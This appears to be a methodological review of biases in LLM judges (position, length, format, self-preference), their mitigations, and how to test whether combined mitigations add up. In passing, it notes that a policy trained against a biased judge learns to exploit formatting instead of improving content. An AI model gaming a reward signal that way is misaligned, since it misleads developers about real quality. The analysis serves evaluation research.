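# Combining bias mitigations for LLM judges, and testing whether their gains add up

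## How LLM judges are biased and what can be done about it

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates text, usually answers written by other language models. Developers use judges because human evaluation is slow and expensive. But judges make systematic errors, called biases. A verdict can depend on the answers' order, length and formatting, and on which model wrote them. Researchers have proposed many mitigations, which are changes to the data, the prompt, the number of calls, the scores or the training intended to reduce a judge's bias or error. Studies have mostly tested these one at a time, but practitioners often apply several at once and hope that the gains are additive, so that two mitigations that each yield three points yield six together.

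### How a judge reaches a verdict

In pairwise judging, the judge receives a prompt with instructions, a user's question and two answers, labelled A and B. It replies with a short explanation and a verdict of A, B or tie. In single-answer scoring, it receives one answer and returns a number, often from 1 to 10. Some set-ups add a reference solution, which helps in subjects such as mathematics, where the judge may not produce the right answer on its own.

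The number of pairings grows quickly, from 45 for ten systems to 190 for twenty. Scoring each answer separately scales better, but two good answers may both get a 9. The two methods can also disagree. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave 29 pairs of strong answers to two small OpenAI models. When the models scored the answers separately, the average gaps were only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. When they had to compare the same answers, they often picked a winner anyway.

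The practice became common in 2023. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models. GPT-4, the strongest judge tested, agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

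Benchmark makers now use LLM judges to rank models, and teams use them to choose between models or prompts. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) describes how some companies also run judges as a test before each release and use them to monitor live applications.

The other large use of LLM judges is in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between answers, and their choices train a reward model, which scores new answers. The model under training, called the policy, then learns to write answers that score well. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes how developers now let judges make many of those choices, or score answers against a rubric specific to the prompt. Bias does more damage in training than in a benchmark, because the policy learns from it. *From Lists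 to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out that a policy can change its formatting more easily than it can improve its content.

### Four biases

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears. Suppose the question is why bread rises, and both answers correctly describe yeast giving off gas. A judge with this bias might pick whichever answer comes first, even after the two are swapped. Labels can have a similar effect. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants in their prompt, they found that an early Claude model favoured the name "Assistant A" as well as the first position.

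Verbosity bias is a preference for a longer answer when the extra length adds nothing. If someone asks how long to hard-boil an egg, one model might answer "ten minutes", while another answers "ten minutes", remarks that timing matters with eggs, and then repeats that the egg needs ten minutes. A judge with verbosity bias picks the second answer.

Longer answers are often better, so preferring them is a bias only when the extra length adds nothing. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tests the two cases separately. In 50 pairs, one answer is a padded version of the other with no new facts, and an unbiased judge should call a tie. In another 25 pairs, one answer is the other cut down to about 40% of its length, and a good judge should prefer the complete one. A judge that chooses the longer answer in both sets has verbosity bias, while one that does so only in the second set is recognising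 completeness.

Format bias is a preference for one presentation over another when the content is the same. For example, a judge might prefer packing tips in bulleted markdown (simple markup that produces headings, bold text and lists) to the same tips in a sentence. Zhang and colleagues test for this bias by removing only one pattern, such as bold text or an emoji, from an answer. An unbiased judge should choose the original over the edited version about half the time.

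Whether such a preference is an error depends on what readers like, and they like formatting too. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 human votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Chatbot Arena. Answers with more bold text won more often, even after controlling for length and vocabulary, so a judge that favours bold text is partly tracking human taste. Soumik tried to measure how much of the preference human taste doesn't explain by showing 30 markdown-and-prose pairs to two human annotators. Four of five judges chose markdown more often than the annotators did. Comparing judges with people is the right test, but this sample was small.

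Self-preference is a judge's preference for answers written by itself or another model from its family. For example, a judge might pick its own solution to a percentage problem, which contains a small mistake, over another model's correct one.

Self-preference is hard to isolate because a strong model may prefer its own answers for being better, and a weak one may pick its own wrong answer because it cannot solve the problem and is guessing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how much more often a judge favors its own wrong answers than another model's. It takes questions that the judge got wrong, replaces the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer, and compares the two votes. If the judge gives its own wrong answer a 40% chance of beating the better answer, and gives the other model's wrong answer a 35% chance,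 its self-preference is five percentage points.

Testing for family preference needs a separate design. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges never score their own output, so any favouritism must be towards related models. The choice of measure also affects whether a judge appears to favour itself. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical answers, a judge called Terra had a score bias of −0.75 on a scale from 0 to 5, meaning that it scored its own answers lower than other judges did. It still ranked those answers above 93.7% of their competitors, which can happen when a judge scores all answers strictly.

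### A signed score for bias

Soumik puts the biases on a common scale. The test uses pairs of equal quality, so the correct verdict is always a tie, and any lean in one direction is bias. For each bias there is a target: the answer in the first slot, the longer answer, the markdown answer or the answer from the judge's own family. The score is

b = P(prefers target) − P(prefers the other),

and it runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a judge sees 50 pairs with the same content in markdown and in plain prose. It picks markdown 30 times, picks prose 8 times and calls 12 ties. Then b = 30/50 − 8/50 = 0.60 − 0.16 = 0.44. A negative score would mean that the judge leans towards prose.

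A judge can score zero by calling all 50 pairs ties, which is perfect, or by picking each side 25 times, which is wrong on every pair but favors neither side overall. Reporting the tie rate next to b helps distinguish these cases.

The order of answers within the pairs also needs balancing. In Soumik's padded pairs, the longer answer comes first 34 times out of 50, so a judge that always picked the first answer would score 34/50 − 16/50 = 0.36 for verbosity. Soumik added mirrored copies of the format pairs, which cancel this effect there.

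### Bias and noise

A judge can also be inconsistent without being biased. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts on different calls. Yagubyan measures this with a flip rate, the share of repeated calls that differ from the most common verdict. If 50 calls give 43 votes for A, 5 for B and 2 ties, the flip rate is 7/50, or 14%. The two models in that study averaged 13.6%. But Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between calls, so some of those flips may come from position bias rather than chance.

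Repeating a judge's calls and taking the majority verdict reduces random noise. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote over 11 calls matched the verdict of all 50 calls with 95% probability on average. But the verdict of all 50 calls can still be biased, because repetition doesn't remove errors that the judge makes consistently.

Reducing a judge's random error can raise its bias score, as an invented example shows. A judge adds 0.8 points to any answer in markdown, and its scores vary from call to call with a standard deviation of 1 point. It scores two equally good answers, one in markdown and one in prose. If the noise is normally distributed, the markdown answer gets the higher score about 71% of the time. Averaging 16 calls per answer cuts the random variation to a quarter of its size but leaves the 0.8 points unchanged. The markdown answer then wins about 99% of the time, and the bias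 score rises from 0.43 to 0.98.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, work out the general version for benchmarks. A model answers n questions m times each, and K judges from a panel of P score every answer. The variance of the model's average score is

$$\frac{Q}{n} + \frac{R}{nm} + \frac{E}{nmK} + \frac{J}{K}\cdot\frac{P-K}{P-1}$$

Here Q is the variation between questions, R is the variation between repeated answers to one question, and E is the leftover noise in individual scores. J, in the last term, measures how much the judges differ in leniency. Adding questions shrinks every term except the last, which shrinks only as more judges take part and reaches zero when the whole panel scores everything. A bias that all the judges share doesn't appear in the formula because it is already part of the panel's average.

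Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" and that data from AI judges is the reverse. If so, averaging reduces noise, which is the smaller part of an AI judge's error. Yagubyan's flip rates suggest that the noise is still considerable when two answers are close.

### Where mitigations act

Mitigations can act on the answers, the prompt, the calls, the scores or the training data.

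The most direct approach is to change the answers before the judge sees them. A script can strip the markdown from both, or convert both to one template. This removes the cue behind format bias, and Soumik recommends it for comparisons between models. However, if the user asked for a table, it also removes formatting they wanted. Paraphrasing can similarly be used to counter self-preference by disguising the author's style. Roytburg and colleagues re-ran an earlier experiment that tried this.

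Changes to the prompt direct the judge's attention. Lail and Markham add one sentence of criteria for each type of task. For mathematics, it tells the judge to look for valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. Such criteria target misjudged priorities more than any named bias. A rubric also requires a separate score on each criterion. With step-by-step reasoning, the judge writes its analysis before the verdict, so the verdict can depend more on the content and less on a first impression. A prompt can also warn the judge about specific biases. The MT-Bench prompt, which Lambert reprints, tells the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. Warnings add almost no computation, but the model may not be able to act on them.

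Position bias can be reduced by changing how the judge is called. In a position swap, the judge sees the pair in both orders, and its verdict stands only if the two calls agree; otherwise the result is a tie. Randomizing the order takes one call instead of two. Each verdict keeps its position bias, but over many pairs the bias helps and hurts every system about equally. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) also shows the judge both orders, but it has no tie rule and reports the average agreement with human labels over the two passes. The two methods can score the same pair of calls differently. If people prefer A and the judge's verdict changes with the order, the judge gets no credit under the tie rule and half credit under averaging.

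Ensembling means averaging or voting over several calls. Repeated calls to one model reduce only noise. Calls to different models also dilute each judge's leniency and self-preference, if the models don't share them. In *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, three judges from three developers grade every essay, partly for this reason. Zhu and colleagues get a similar effect for less money by rotating the judges, so that each scores an equal share of the answers. But according to *CARE* (2026), biases can compound when an evaluation pools many judges, in ways that fixes for a single judge don't address.

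Corrections to the scores come after the judging is over. A length penalty subtracts points as an answer gets longer. Regression controls estimate the effect of length and format from the data and then remove it. Zilinskas and colleagues fit a model of this form to human votes, adapting a method that other researchers had built to correct automatic judges for length:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta f\Big)$$

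The function σ turns a number into a probability. Each β is the strength of one system. Each Δf is the difference between the two answers on one feature, such as the amount of bold text, and γ_f is the weight of that feature. The adjusted leaderboard ranks the systems by β alone.

This adjustment corrects the rankings but not the individual verdicts. It also assumes that features such as length are irrelevant to quality, but a longer answer may be more complete. In the French data, the full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but comparisons with outside benchmarks gave no sign that the adjusted ranking measured ability better. Zilinskas and colleagues advise publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

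The last place to intervene is the data that trains a judge or reward model. Filtering removes examples in which the preferred answer has the unwanted feature, so the model has less chance to learn the association. Counterfactual pairs, in which the two answers differ only in length or format and the label does not reward the difference, train the model directly to ignore these features. Both methods target systematic bias. Filtering alone may not be enough. When Zhang and colleagues removed every example with bold text, the resulting reward model was still biased towards bold.

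### Two meanings of a gain in human preference

Claims that a mitigation improves "human preference" can refer to either of two measurements. One is agreement, the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the human label. If a judge matches the human labels on 130 of 200 pairs without the mitigation and 142 with it, agreement rises from 65% to 71%. This means the judge has become better at predicting existing labels, not that any chatbot has improved.

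The other measurement is whether people prefer the outputs of a system that developers selected or trained with the judge, which agreement figures can't show. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a blind test in which human annotators compared a trained policy with the model it started from. By majority vote, the trained policy won 50.7% of the comparisons, lost 8.7%, and tied the rest. The test was small, and the annotators were not experts.

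A gain in a judge's agreement may not carry over to the policy trained with it, or vice versa. Agreement is measured on a fixed set of answers, while a policy in training keeps producing new ones and drifts towards whatever the judge rewards. A weakness that rarely matters in the fixed set, such as a preference for emojis, can come to matter in every answer the policy produces. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) measures the two separately for this reason, and tests whether the judge with the higher accuracy on fixed pairs also trains the better policy.

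Conversely, a mitigation may correct many verdicts without changing which of two systems comes out ahead. Agreement then rises, but the developers ship the same model they would have shipped without the mitigation. Soumik mainly reports agreement figures, while Lail and Markham report how often a judge picks the one answer in four that a benchmark marks as correct. Neither study surveyed people about whether they liked the resulting systems better.

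## Setting the baseline and the human yardstick

A gain is the difference between two scores, so its size depends on the baseline as well as the mitigation. A baseline that uses a poor prompt or a single noisy call leaves more room for improvement than a good one. The rule for scoring ties and the choice of human labels can also change the gain, even if the judge's verdicts stay the same.

### Auditing the judge's biases

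Knowing which biases a judge has helps in choosing mitigations. Soumik audited five judges on pairs of equal quality, using the signed score b. Position bias was at most 0.04 for every judge, while format and verbosity bias varied widely. The last column of the table below comes from the small human check on 30 markdown-and-prose pairs.

| Judge | Format bias | Verbosity bias | Chose markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
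| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 53% |
| Two human annotators | | | 57% |

A mitigation can do little where the bias it targets is already near zero. Stripping the markdown could make a large difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro but hardly any to GPT-4o. A length penalty might suit Llama, but it would push Claude Sonnet 4 further towards shorter answers, which it already slightly preferred. Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025, and newer models have replaced these judges, so anyone using a current model needs a new audit.

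A position swap can still be useful when the position score is low. Soumik measured position bias by showing the judge the same answer twice, which makes a tie easy to recognize. On 400 MT-Bench pairs with different answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash called 17 ties in a single pass and 51 after a position swap. The swap records a tie whenever the two verdicts disagree, so at least about 34 verdicts must have changed with the order or by chance. Such changes can cancel out and leave no average preference for either slot, so an audit should also show the judge pairs of different answers in both orders.

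The judge is also worth checking against trivial rules, such as always picking the first answer. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes this check, and one judge's accuracy was 58.1%, exactly what that rule would score. The judge was right on every item where the first answer was correct and wrong on all the others. Its accuracy looked better than chance only because the benchmark put the correct answer first more than half the time.

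### Prompt, model and reasoning

Two reasonable prompts can produce very different baselines. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) gave judges pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. Claude 3.5 picked the correct answer 68% of the time with the prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark and 59% with the prompt from the AlpacaEval benchmark. In mathematics, the scores were 86% and 63%. A mitigation added to the weaker prompt could gain nine points overall merely by supplying what the stronger prompt already includes.

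Published scores may not show this choice. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the judge has to find the one correct answer among four. The paper tests each judge with two prompts, one asking for the best of the four answers and one asking for a separate rating of each, and reports the higher score. A team that only collects ratings can't use the published score as its baseline, because that score may come from the other prompt.

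Accuracy can also stay level while the types of error change. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten models were given the correct answers to difficult exam questions and marked 600 responses as correct or incorrect. Longer prompts barely changed accuracy, but the share of errors that involved accepting a wrong answer fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. This change matters if the judge is meant to block bad answers before a release, and a baseline that records only accuracy would not show it.

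The choice of model made the most difference in that study, so the baseline should use the same model as the mitigated judge. The headline result in Lail and Markham doesn't. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 85.8% on RewardBench 2 with two mitigations, task-specific criteria and averaging over repeated calls. A single plain call to a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 72.3%. The gap of 13.5 points is a sum of two differences:

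(Haiku with mitigations − Haiku alone) + (Haiku alone − Sonnet alone) = 13.5

The paper's text and tables give no single-call score for Haiku, so readers can't tell how much the mitigations added. They would have added 20.8 points if Haiku alone scored 65%, but 10.8 if it scored 75%.

A mismatch of this kind can also understate the gain from the mitigations. An earlier version of the paper, *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026), covers only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models, and it does give single-call scores for the smaller ones. GPT-5.4 mini scored 64.8% with a single call and 81.5% with both mitigations, a gain of 16.7 points. Measured against the full GPT-5.4's single-call score of 71.7%, the gain would be only 9.8 points. The full model's gain over its own single-call score was 11.9 points.

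The cross-model comparison can tell a buyer whether a cheap model with mitigations beats an expensive one without them, but it doesn't show how much the mitigations contributed. A team can't work that out by assuming that one model is generally the better judge, because rankings can change with the setup. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had the same ten models rate how toxic sentences were, GLM-5.3 ranked first under four combinations of prompt and rating scale and ninth under two others.

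The reasoning setting needs the same treatment. Lail and Markham switched reasoning off throughout, which keeps their conditions comparable but probably lowers every score. Switching it off may also enlarge some gains. On a single call, the added sentence of criteria raised GPT-5.4's accuracy in mathematics from 61.2% to 73.2%, but a judge that already works through each step might benefit less from a reminder to check the steps.

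Vaugrante and Hagendorff found almost no difference in accuracy between low and medium reasoning effort, but their setup limits what this result shows. Their judges had the answer key and averaged 96.5% accuracy, so extra reasoning had little left to improve. Most of the "correct" labels came from the judges' own near-unanimous verdicts. The comparison also doesn't show what happens when reasoning is off.

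### Equal numbers of calls

Many mitigations use more than one call, and extra calls can raise the score even without a mitigation. In the GPT-5.4 data, the plain prompt scored 71.7% with one call per answer, 77.3% with the average of two, 78.4% with three and 81.5% with eight. A new mitigation that needs two calls and scores 76% would beat one plain call by 4.3 points but fall 1.3 points short of two plain calls, which cost about the same.

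The size of the GPT-5.4 gain also depends on the baseline. Combining criteria with eight calls beats one plain call by 11.9 points, which is the gain from both changes together. It beats eight plain calls by only 2.1 points, which is what the criteria add for a team that already makes eight calls.

The fair control for a position swap is to call the judge twice with the answers in the same order and apply the same tie rule. Any disagreement between those two calls is noise, and any extra disagreement when the order is swapped comes from position. Soumik compares the swap with a single call, so the reported gains could come from showing the judge both orders, from calling it twice, or from both.

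Methods that use the same number of ratings can differ in cost. Lail and Markham requested all eight ratings at once, so they paid for the prompt only once, and eight ratings cost about five times as much as one. A position swap changes the prompt, so both versions must be paid for. A cheaper model can also score higher for a similar price. Eight ratings from GPT-5.4 mini cost 1.2 times as much as one from the full model and scored 79.2%, while a single full-model rating with the criteria added cost 1.1 times as much and scored 74.7%. The smaller model is therefore the better baseline for a team choosing on price.

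Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, also affects the gain. With a single call, GPT-5.4 scored about the same at temperature 0 (72.5%) as at temperature 1 (71.7%). Averaging eight calls added 4.6 points at temperature 0 and 9.8 at temperature 1. So two teams with nearly identical baselines could report ensembling gains that differ by about a factor of two.

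### Scoring ties

A judge that rates answers from 1 to 10 often gives several the same rating. Lail and Markham count an item as correct only if the right answer alone has the highest average, so a tie for the highest counts as wrong. With one call, GPT-5.4 tied on 20.4% of items. Averaging eight calls gave scores such as 8.25 and 8.5 instead of whole numbers, and ties fell to 4.5% while accuracy rose by 9.8 points.

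With one call, the judge was right on 71.7% of items, tied on 20.4% and wrong on 7.9%. With eight calls, it was right on 81.5%, tied on 4.5% and wrong on 14.0%. Ties fell by 15.9 points, of which 9.8 went to right answers and 6.1 to wrong ones. Averaging made the judge more decisive, and it was right more often than wrong on the newly decided items, but it also made more clear mistakes.

Other tie rules give different gains from the same ratings. When scoring ratings, Malik and colleagues give half a point for a two-way tie that includes the correct answer, a third for a three-way tie and a quarter for a four-way tie. A third option is to drop tied items.

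| Tie rule | One call | Eight calls | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tie is wrong | 71.7% | 81.5% | +9.8 |
| A tie earns half a point | 81.9% | 83.7% | +1.8 |
| Tied items dropped | 90.1% | 85.3% | −4.8 |

The middle row assumes that every tie is between two answers, one of them correct. Some ties will involve more than two answers or leave out the correct one, so the gain under the benchmark's own rule is probably between 1.8 and 9.8 points. The last row is also misleading, because dropping ties removes the items that are hardest for the single-call judge. Still, a reader who sees only "+9.8" can't tell that much of the gain depends on counting ties as errors. If the application needs a forced choice, a fairer baseline would break the single-call ties at random.

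Pairwise judging is also complicated by ties in the human labels. In Soumik's MT-Bench sample, people called 97 of the 400 pairs ties, and a verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label exactly. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only 12 tie verdicts, so it could have matched at most 315 labels (79%). It matched 264 (66%). Among the pairs that people didn't call ties, the same verdicts match between 83% and 87% of the labels.

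Exact matching also helps explain how a position swap can raise agreement when position bias is close to zero. The swap adds ties, and some of them fall on pairs that people also judged to be ties. If the labels contain no ties, the swap can't raise the score, because it can only leave a verdict unchanged or turn it into a tie, which counts as wrong.

Correcting agreement for chance doesn't remove the effect of tie rates. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collects human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, had eight judges choose between A, B and tie. The judges differed widely in how often they chose "tie", which changed both their raw and chance-corrected agreement with each other. A report of a gain should therefore state the tie rule and give the tie rates before and after the mitigation.

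### Whose labels count

Many studies never compare their LLM judge with people. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of language-processing papers that found fewer than 8% of studies using an LLM judge explicitly validated it against human judgement.

Some benchmark labels come from models rather than people. For the factuality questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge which answers were accurate and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to check, then discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two disagreed. They chose to label correctness rather than preference because preference labels are subjective. But a judge that gains three points on those questions agrees more often with two other models, and the benchmark treats any mistake those models share as correct.

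Frick and colleagues use separate datasets for the two kinds of label. One has 16,038 votes from 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena, and they exclude ties when they compute a judge's accuracy. These votes reflect the preferences of people who visit that site and choose to vote, who may want different things from, say, doctors reading clinical summaries. The other dataset has answers that a program can check, so style can't affect the label, but it doesn't measure preferences and covers only questions with a checkable answer. A mitigation could plausibly improve a judge's accuracy on one dataset and reduce it on the other, for instance by making the judge ignore formatting that voters like.

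Annotators should also give their verdicts before they see the judge's. The essay *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes an experiment in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually accepted it, even when it was wrong. Labels collected that way would inflate human agreement with whichever judge the annotators saw. Independent grading is also difficult, according to the essay, because people refine their criteria as they grade, and two annotators can read the same rubric differently.

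### Human agreement as a ceiling

Because people disagree, no judge can match every human label. The usual yardstick is how often two people agree with each other, but this is not quite the maximum for a judge. Suppose every pair of answers has a typical preference, and each annotator independently reports it with probability p. Two annotators agree if both report it or both miss it:

$$\text{human–human agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

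If each annotator gives the typical preference with probability p = 0.8, two annotators agree 68% of the time. A judge that always gave the typical preference would agree with any one annotator 80% of the time. So a judge can score above human–human agreement without anything being wrong, and the highest agreement it can reach in this example is 80%.

Pooling the labels also changes the agreement rate. If three such annotators vote, their majority gives the typical preference 89.6% of the time. A judge exactly as reliable as one annotator would then match the majority label 74% of the time, whereas two individual annotators would agree 68% of the time. Comparing these rates makes the judge appear six points better than a person, even though the two are equally reliable.

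This matters for a current disagreement in the field. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) concludes from earlier work that well-prompted judges reach or exceed the human ceiling in subjective domains. Part of its evidence is that GPT-4 matched the human consensus more often than individual raters did. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) uses a stricter comparison. It compares both the judge and one held-out annotator with the remaining annotators, separately for items on which people agree and items on which they don't.

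On three software engineering benchmarks, covering code summaries, descriptions of code changes and code readability, the best judges fell below the matched human baseline overall. GPT-4-turbo had seemed to do better than people on contested code summaries, but a control that used only human ratings showed the same advantage. These results may not apply to chat answers. Even so, claims that a judge outperforms people are weak without this kind of matched comparison.

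Recent figures show how much the ceiling varies between tasks. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of annotators decided whether 90 chatbot responses broke a given rule. They agreed with each other 88.9% of the time and with the LLM judge 86.7% of the time. With so few responses, this gap could easily be due to chance. If the model above holds, p is about 0.94, so an ideal judge could have agreed with the annotators roughly 94% of the time.

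The same study also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.76 between people and 0.71 between people and the judge. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found an average of 0.80 between people on 1,994 items with three annotations each, and used it as the standard for 54 judges. For the sentence ratings in Vaugrante and Hagendorff, a similar measure called Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86 for sentiment but 0.68 for toxicity. These figures come from different tasks and statistics, so none of them can serve as the ceiling for another benchmark. That ceiling has to come from annotators who label the same items as the judge.

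The ceiling limits the total gain from any set of mitigations. If a judge starts at 75% and the ceiling is 80%, two mitigations that each gain three points alone can't gain six together. A three-point gain also closes a larger share of the gap to the ceiling for this judge than for one starting at 50%.

### When a preference for a format is quality

Human labels also determine how much of a judge's format preference counts as bias. Soumik's two annotators chose markdown 57% of the time and prose 43%, a signed score of about 0.13. GPT-4o chose markdown 53% of the time and prose 40%, with the rest ties, so its score is also 0.13. If the judge is meant to predict what readers like, GPT-4o needs no correction on these pairs, and a mitigation that reduced its score to zero would make it worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 97% of the time and prose 3%, a score of 0.94, and most of that is bias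 by the human standard.

If a judge's job is to find the correct answer, it makes an error when it picks a neatly formatted wrong solution over a correct one in plain text, even if all readers prefer the formatted one. A team has to decide whether the judge should find correct answers or predict human preferences before it can say whether a mitigation for format bias has helped.

The human figure is shaky. One of the two annotators was the paper's author, who knew what the test was for. A third volunteer picked the first answer in all 30 pairs, and Soumik excluded those labels. The two annotators chose markdown 63% and 50% of the time and agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The 95% confidence interval for their combined rate runs from about 44% to 70%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97% is far above that interval, but Llama's 73% is only just above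 it.

An overall rate may also be the wrong yardstick, because the judges' preference depended heavily on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 had a format bias of 1.00 on mathematics, meaning it chose markdown every time, and 0.00 on creative writing. GPT-4o preferred prose for creative writing, with a score of −0.45. Soumik suggests that headings, lists and code blocks may make technical answers easier to read. Thirty pairs are too few to show whether people's preferences vary in the same way. If readers strongly favour markdown for mathematics and dislike it in creative writing, a judge that does the same is tracking quality, and stripping the markdown from every answer would remove formatting that readers value in mathematics.

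## Designing a test of whether gains add

Once a team has settled its baseline and its human labels, it needs four set-ups to test whether two mitigations add: the baseline, each mitigation alone, and both together. Call the judge's agreement with the human labels in these set-ups y(0), y(A), y(B) and y(AB). The interaction is

$$I = y(AB) - y(A) - y(B) + y(0)$$

The interaction, I, is the joint gain from mitigations A and B minus the sum of their separate gains. It also equals the gain from adding B to a judge that already has A, minus the gain from adding B to the baseline. If I is zero, the gains add. If it is negative, the pair gains less than the sum, and if it is positive, the pair gains more.

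Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2019), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, use the same formula for field experiments in economics. They found 27 experiments in leading journals that combined treatments, and 19 of these left interactions out of the main analysis. Without the interactions, the estimated effect of A mixes its effect alone with its effect when B is present. When they added the interactions back, 29 of 55 significant results were no longer significant.

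### Fixes and breakages

A gain in agreement is a net count, because a mitigation usually fixes some wrong verdicts and breaks some right ones. In Soumik's data, a position swap fixed 31 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 400 verdicts and broke 12, a net gain of 19. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it fixed 19 and broke 16, so 35 changes produced a net gain of 3. Whether the gains from two mitigations add up depends on which verdicts each one fixes and breaks.

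Suppose a judge matches the human label on 700 of 1,000 pairs. Mitigation A corrects 60 errors and introduces 20 new ones, and mitigation B corrects 50 and introduces 20. The last three rows of the table show possible results of using both.

| Set-up | Fixed | Broken | Correct | Gain (points) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | | 700 | | |
| A alone | 60 | 20 | 740 | +4 | |
| B alone | 50 | 20 | 730 | +3 | |
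| Both, additive | 110 | 40 | 770 | +7 | 0 |
| Both, overlapping | 80 | 40 | 740 | +4 | −3 |
| Both, conflicting | 75 | 85 | 690 | −1 | −8 |

A and B change the verdicts on different pairs in the additive case, but share 30 fixes in the overlapping case. For example, a length penalty and a prompt warning about length might correct the same verdicts that wrongly favoured padded answers. Once A has corrected those verdicts, adding B gains nothing.

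In the conflicting case, using both mitigations undoes 35 of the fixes and breaks 45 verdicts that neither mitigation breaks alone. The judge ends up worse than the baseline, even though each mitigation helped by itself. This could happen if both push the judge towards shorter answers and together push it too far.

Two mitigations can have an interaction of zero even when they act on many of the same items. If A and B share 20 fixes and break the same 20 verdicts, the pair fixes 90 verdicts, breaks 20 and gains exactly seven points, the sum of their separate gains. The counts of fixed and broken verdicts are therefore worth reporting alongside the interaction.

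### Percentage points and log-odds

Mitigations can be additive on one scale and not on another. The odds of a correct verdict are p/(1 − p), so a judge that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. Log-odds are the logarithm of this number. Suppose each of two mitigations doubles the odds, and together they quadruple them. They are then exactly additive in log-odds, whatever the baseline. In percentage points, the result depends on where the judge starts:

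| Baseline | One mitigation | Both | Sum of gains | Joint gain | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 26.7 | 30.0 | +3.3 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 80.0% | 33.3 | 30.0 | −3.3 |
| 80% | 88.9% | 94.1% | 17.8 | 14.1 | −3.7 |

Suppose a judge starts at 80% and two mitigations each add 8.9 points when used alone. Adding the gains would give 97.8%, but the judge only reaches 94.1% with both. A team that measures gains in points would report that the mitigations partly overlap, while another team with a weaker judge would report that the same two mitigations reinforce each other.

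The starting point also affects comparisons between judges. In Lail and Markham's data, averaging eight calls added 9.8 points for GPT-5.4 and 19.1 for GPT-5.4 nano, a much smaller model that started about 19 points lower. The small model's gain is almost twice as large in points but only about 1.5 times as large in log-odds, so its lower starting point explains part, but not all, of the difference.

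Percentage points suit a team that wants to know how many more verdicts will be right. Log-odds are better for comparing judges with different baselines, but they assume accuracy can reach 100%. If disagreement between people limits the judge's accuracy to about 80%, the combined gain can be smaller than the sum of the separate gains even in log-odds.

Changing the scale can create or remove an interaction, so researchers have to choose the scale before they see the results, and they should state it clearly in their reports. Soumik describes a logistic regression, which normally gives effects in log-odds, but reports the coefficients as changes in probability.

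### Which set-ups to run

Running every combination of k mitigations takes 2^k set-ups, which is eight for three mitigations and 32 for five. Smaller designs leave some combinations out.

| Design | Three mitigations | Five mitigations | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 4 | 6 | Each gain over the baseline |
| One at a time, plus the full stack | 5 | 7 | Whether the whole stack adds |
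| Adding in sequence | 4 | 6 | The joint gain, and each step in one order |
| Removing one from the full stack | 4 | 6 | The loss from each removal |
| Full factorial | 8 | 32 | Every gain and interaction |
| Half of the factorial | 4 | 16 | Depends on the number of mitigations |

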